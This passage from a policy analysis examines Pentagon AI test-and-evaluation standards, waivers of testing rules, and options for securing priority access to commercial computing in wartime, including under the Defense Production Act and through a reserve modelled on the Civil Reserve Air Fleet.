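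The project with the closest name is U.S. Special Operations Command's Autonomous Warfare Proving Ground at NASA's Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. It is a physical site where the command wants to test unmanned systems from the seabed to low Earth orbit, with laboratories, electronic-warfare equipment and links to simulation computers. DefenseScoop's *SOCOM seeks autonomous warfare proving ground* (2026) traced the project to the Pentagon's "Drone Dominance" initiative, so the Action Plan probably did not cause it.

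The notice for SOFWERX's *JATF Autonomous Warfare Proving Ground Collaborative Event* describes the current site as a large shared facility "in need of repair with minimal manning". Companies had until about mid-October 2026 to submit their technology, after which the command planned to shortlist submissions and hear pitches. Construction is unlikely to have got far by December.

### Standards for assessing AI

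The Pentagon needs standards for judging the results of AI tests, wherever it runs them. Section 1533 of the 2026 NDAA requires the defense secretary to form a cross-functional team to assess AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the team must write a department-wide framework that covers performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. There is no clear public evidence that the team has finished the framework.

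NSPM-11 separately gave the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence until 3 October 2026 to submit standardized test methods to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. After their review, the methods would be published only "where appropriate", so they may exist without being public. NSPM-11 doesn't mention the Section 1533 framework, and contractors could face different tests for the same system unless officials coordinate the two.

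The Pentagon already had rules to build on. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers live-fire and operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational testing, troops try out equipment in realistic conditions. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. It came out two months after the Action Plan, but the testing office had scheduled it for 2024.

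Work on tools for testing models has also begun. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the intelligence director's office asked industry for an "evaluation harness", software that would put any company's AI through the same government tests. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), the two offices wanted it to simulate failing networks, attack models automatically, and compare the work of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They also wanted benchmarks that developers could not easily game. The harness would provide some of the frontier-model testing that Kraprayoon of IAPS had called for, but not a simulated battlefield for drones.

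Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, argued in a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School that Hegseth's strategy and the NDAA set timelines and deliverables without fixing old problems in how the services buy technology. The worry is reasonable for testing too, since a framework does little good if program offices lack the staff or contract terms to apply it.

The Action Plan also called for the Pentagon to keep refining its Responsible AI guidance. Hegseth's strategy instead redefined the term, under a heading that includes "Out with Utopian Idealism". It rejects models with "ideological" tuning and suppliers' usage limits. It also required the CDAO to write benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days and to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. Objectivity is worth measuring, but a model that answers political questions neutrally can still mistake a bus for a missile launcher.

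It is unclear how much of the older guidance survived. The ethical principles behind it are better protected, because Congress made compliance with them part of the Section 1533 framework. The plan also proposed a DARPA research program on interpretability, control and robustness. NSPM-11 told agencies in general to prioritize such work, but it is unclear whether DARPA has started the program.

### Speed and testing

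The Action Plan called for the military's use of AI to be secure and reliable. NSPM-11 defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The Pentagon can establish that a system meets this definition only by testing it.

Hegseth's strategy is ambiguous about testing. It calls on the department to eliminate "blockers to" a list of activities that includes "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean removing whatever holds up testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth counted the testing rules themselves as obstacles.

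The strategy also told the under secretary for research to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not found in a statute. On its face, this power covers the 2024 testing manual. The board cannot abolish the Section 1533 team, but it might be able to exempt a program from the team's rules. Section 1507 of the same NDAA protects some testing capacity by requiring a certification to Congress before the defense secretary can eliminate certain cyber teams that support operational tests. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the board is cutting paperwork or safety checks.

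The Pentagon argues for speed on the grounds that military AI is a race and that forces learn fastest by giving tools to operators and improving those tools within days. Stanley told Congress that traditional programs too often delivered equipment that was obsolete on arrival or solved the wrong problem. He said Maven and a Pentagon data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, and argued that the question was no longer whether the technology worked.

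Combat does provide evidence that a simulator cannot, because a real enemy does things the simulator's designers never thought of. But the 13,000 figure is only the number of targets struck. Judging reliability would require figures for mistaken targets, civilian deaths and system failures, which Stanley's statement does not give. A proving ground would also make it less risky to deploy models quickly. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release, and a good simulator could run thousands of missions on each update in that time.

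The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objects that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians. It argues that these cuts make it harder to ensure that AI-augmented systems will work as promised. The institute also considered Biden's rules on AI risk inadequate.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interpreted NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. That fairly describes its overall direction, but the memorandum is firmer on testing than Hegseth's strategy. It requires "rigorous" security and functionality measures, including testing, and orders the defense secretary to update the department's policies to match. Because a presidential memorandum outranks Hegseth's, the board should not excuse a system from testing altogether. However, NSPM-11 sets no minimum for testing, so the board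 could still waive a great deal of it.

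## Can the Pentagon claim commercial computing power in an emergency?

The Pentagon can probably get priority over other customers for commercial computing power under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law whose current extension ends on 11 December 2026. However, much of that capacity would be useless for classified work. The Action Plan called for the Pentagon to settle terms with companies in advance, but no such agreement appears to be public.

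### Why the military could run short

Private companies own most advanced AI processors and have committed much of their capacity to other customers. In Nguyen and Horowitz's commentary on NSPM-11, Nguyen described AI as a technology the government did not design, cannot replicate and "cannot easily walk away from". In peacetime the Pentagon can rent what it needs. But a war could multiply its demand within days, as analysts fed far more satellite images and intercepted messages into models. Other customers might already be using the providers' machines.

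CNAS (2026) argued that defense and national-security demand for tokens, the small units of text that models process, far exceeds even optimistic forecasts of the government's own supply. It said the military should adopt commercial infrastructure as readily as it has adopted commercial models, instead of insisting on custom data centers that only the government uses.

### What an agreement would have to settle

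The plan calls for agreements that "codify priority access". Such an agreement would need at least six terms. The table gives a hypothetical example, with invented figures, in which a cloud provider with 100,000 AI processors pledges to make 20% of them available within 72 hours.

| Term | What it settles | Hypothetical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Who can activate the pledge, and when | The defense secretary, in writing, during a declared emergency that involves a major conflict |
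| Quantity | How much capacity, and of what kind | 20,000 recent processors, linked in groups of at least 4,000 |
| Notice | How fast the provider must deliver | All 20,000 within 72 hours |
| Security level | What data the machines may handle | 4,000 approved for secret data, 16,000 for unclassified work |
| Payment | What the government pays before and during use | A yearly standby fee, plus $3 per processor per hour of use |
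| Displaced customers | Who loses service, and who compensates them | Interruptible jobs stop first, hospitals keep their service, and the government covers refunds |

At that price, using all 20,000 processors for 30 days (720 hours) would cost $43.2 million, plus the standby fee. The Pentagon could easily afford that, but finding the machines would be harder. Suppose 5,000 processors are idle and another 9,000 are running jobs that customers agreed could be interrupted in return for a discount. The provider would still have to take 6,000 from customers with firm contracts, who could sue unless those contracts allow for an emergency. A customer training a model can save its progress and resume later, but an online service that loses its processors immediately slows down or fails. The provider would also have to erase customers' data, install military software and test the machines, all within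 three days.

Vague wording on quantity would also cause problems. If the provider doubled in size, a pledge of 20% of its processors would grow from 20,000 to 40,000, while a pledge of 20,000 would stay the same. The provider could meet either pledge with its oldest chips unless the contract set a minimum performance. The links between processors also matter, because training one large model requires them to exchange data constantly. If the 20,000 were scattered across ten sites, they would be poor at this, though they could still answer many separate questions.

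### Why classified work is harder

In the example, only 4,000 of the 20,000 processors can handle secret data. Many real commercial sites would have none. Computers that process secret data need approved buildings, networks cut off from the internet and staff with security clearances, and nobody can arrange these in 72 hours. Even for unclassified work, ChatGPT took nearly seven months to go from announcement to launch on GenAI.mil. The provider would have to prepare the secure processors in peacetime, and the Pentagon would probably have to pay for it.

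The Pentagon could still use the other 16,000 processors to plan supply deliveries or translate public broadcasts, which would free government machines for secret work.

DefenseScoop reported that eight companies reached agreements with the Pentagon in May 2026 to deploy their AI on its classified networks. The agreements should make more models available for classified work, but there is no public sign that the deals reserve any processors for a crisis.

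The Action Plan's proposed standards for high-security data centers would help, because companies need to know the requirements before they can build to them. Under the text in AGORA, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST are to develop the standards with industry. Hegseth promised in his January 2026 strategy to work on them but set no deadline. By late August NIST had produced only an initial draft, and it is unclear whether a final version has followed.

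### Jumping the queue by law

The Pentagon can sometimes get priority over a company's other customers without the company's consent. Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts for "materials and services" when needed for national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Pentagon uses this power by placing priority-rated orders. A company that receives one must generally accept it, put it ahead of unrated orders if it could not otherwise deliver on time, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. It can refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, so a cloud company with no classified facilities could turn down a classified job.

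Title I does not let the government take over a data center. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

Cloud computing probably counts as a service under Title I, though the fit is imperfect. A factory that receives a rated order can often make other customers wait, but a fully booked cloud provider would have to cut customers off in the middle of their work. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024), a university policy program, argued that the government could use the Act to buy AI processors ahead of other buyers. That is legally simpler because a processor is clearly a material. But new processors need a building, power and cooling, and might not be running before a short war ended.

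The Act sets a stricter test for "scarce and critical" materials, under which the president must find that defense needs cannot be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a condition on Title I in general, but the statute applies it only to controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. An order for one provider's 20,000 processors should not need such a finding, but rationing the whole country's supply would.

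Congress has been extending the Defense Production Act for a few months at a time. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. The 2026 NDAA then moved its expiry from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law took effect in early September and funds the government until 11 December (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, *Division A*, shows that it also extends the Act until then. Trump said in October that he would invoke the Act to spend $150 million on fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

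The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies cannot sign new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones while the Act is expired. They can arguably still place new rated orders under a rated contract they signed earlier, if it lets them order as needed. The Pentagon therefore has a practical reason to negotiate a standing contract for emergency computing early, since it might still be able to use that contract during a lapse.

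The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would extend the law to September 2031. It would also limit Title I to formally declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That would bring the law closer to the Action Plan's trigger, a national emergency. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June appears to have been an attempt to attach the bill to the 2027 NDAA, but its outcome is unclear.

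Some critics want presidents to use the Act less. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that a law for mobilizing industry in wartime has become a general tool of economic intervention, under an ever wider definition of national defense. The complaint is mainly about subsidies, and a wartime order for computing is much closer to the law's original purpose. But the complaint does apply to the conditions for issuing one. If officials could claim a company's processors whenever AI seemed important to national security, the company's other customers could never be sure of their service.

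### The airline model

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet is a voluntary alternative in which US airlines commit selected aircraft by contract for emergencies when the military needs more airlift than its own planes can provide, according to Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. In return, the airlines get preference for the Pentagon's peacetime passenger and cargo business. The military can activate the fleet in stages, taking a few aircraft for a regional crisis and many more for a national mobilization. It has activated the fleet for the Gulf War of 1990–91, the Iraq war and the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan.

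A computing reserve could copy much of the air fleet's design. Companies would pledge capacity in stages, keep their own staff running the machines, and receive peacetime contracts in return. Regular drills could test whether a provider that promised 20,000 processors in 72 hours could deliver them. The program could coexist with the Defense Production Act, on which the air fleet was founded. Companies might prefer negotiated terms to a compulsory order.

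The incentive may be weaker for cloud companies than for airlines, though. An airline with empty seats welcomes steady government business, but a cloud company that can sell all its capacity has less reason to risk losing some. Security is also a bigger obstacle for cloud companies, since a passenger jet can carry soldiers with little modification. Companies would also have to trust the government not to activate the pledge lightly. Horowitz wrote that the White House had spent 18 months showing its belief that executive power has no constraints, and a company with that worry would want narrow conditions for activating the pledge.

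### Building the Pentagon's own capacity

The Pentagon has put more public effort into expanding its regular supply of computing than into emergency access. The Department of War's January 2026 strategy promises "substantial resources" for computing, from data centers to equipment in the field. The department plans to benefit from the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are investing in AI, and to use a science platform that the Energy Department is building under its Genesis Mission. The strategy's paragraph on compute gives no budget or deadline and does not mention priority in an emergency.

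NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, was more specific. It ordered a roadmap by 3 September 2026 that is meant to give every national-security agency adequate computing, partly through new high-security facilities. The roadmap should also cover the AI test range. It is unclear whether officials finished it. The memorandum does not require the roadmap to include priority access to commercial machines.

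The most expensive proposal is the AI Arsenal, for which the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion in fiscal 2027. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the Pentagon wants to replace scattered clusters of processors with government-owned supercomputers at several sites, in hardened data centers that meet the standard for handling the most sensitive intelligence. When DefenseScoop asked about the vision behind the initiative, an official cited the Action Plan's emphasis on AI infrastructure. The plan plausibly influenced the proposal, but it had asked only for security standards and more use of classified computing, not government-owned supercomputers on this scale.

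Much of the money may depend on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The Pentagon's total request of $1.45 trillion assumed $350 billion from reconciliation, which Congress still had to approve. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports that a new $4.2 billion line, "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", relied entirely on reconciliation. It is unclear whether that $4.2 billion is part of the $29.5 billion.

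Congress does not appear to have funded the AI Arsenal by early December 2026. In its version of the 2027 NDAA, the Senate Armed Services Committee backed the president's regular defense request but not the reconciliation money, and the NDAA authorizes spending without providing the cash. The Senate's defense spending bill was still a committee draft on 15 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, 2026). The stopgap law generally bars the Pentagon from using its funds to start new programs.

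The Armed Services Committee also wanted the Pentagon to write a strategy for private data centers on military bases. These could be a useful compromise, since companies would pay for the computers and the military would control physical access. The Pentagon would still need a contract giving it priority over other customers.

Owning computers is the surest way to have some available on the first day of a war. But the Pentagon would have to buy enough for the worst case and replace them as they aged, and many might sit idle in peacetime. It seems more sensible to use government machines for the most secret work and reserve commercial capacity for a surge in demand.

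### Stopping companies from disabling AI systems

Access to hardware doesn't help the military if a company can switch off the software that runs on it. NSPM-11 therefore directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The background is clearly the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

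This rule protects the availability of models, while priority access would protect that of hardware. In the hypothetical example, the Pentagon would get little use from the 20,000 processors if a developer could withdraw its model, or from a guaranteed model if every query had to wait for a free processor. The two protections overlap when a cloud company moves processors from a military system to another customer, because that would degrade the system. The rule would then protect the Pentagon's existing capacity but not add to it.

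Rented machines cannot literally satisfy the rule, because whoever runs a data center can cut the power. A contract can only forbid a shutdown and penalize a company that does it anyway. For stronger protection, the Pentagon could run its own copy of a model on government computers that the developer cannot access. That would use more of its scarce secure computing, and the Pentagon would have to install every update itself. It would also need its own way to shut down a faulty system, since the developer could no longer do so.

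Nguyen argues that the government should reduce its dependence by using its bargaining power as one of the industry's largest customers. It should offer lucrative contracts, forbid kill switches, and buy from several rival suppliers so that none becomes a choke point. Emil Michael made a similar case in May, telling CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", Breaking Defense reported.

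Rival suppliers protect the government better against one company's refusal than against a shortage. Competing AI developers often rent from the same few cloud companies and use chips from the same manufacturer, so a surge in demand could affect them all. Nguyen also wants Congress to fund more computing power through defense legislation, which would address a shortage more directly. The government's bargaining power is greatest before a war, when it can still wait for better terms.
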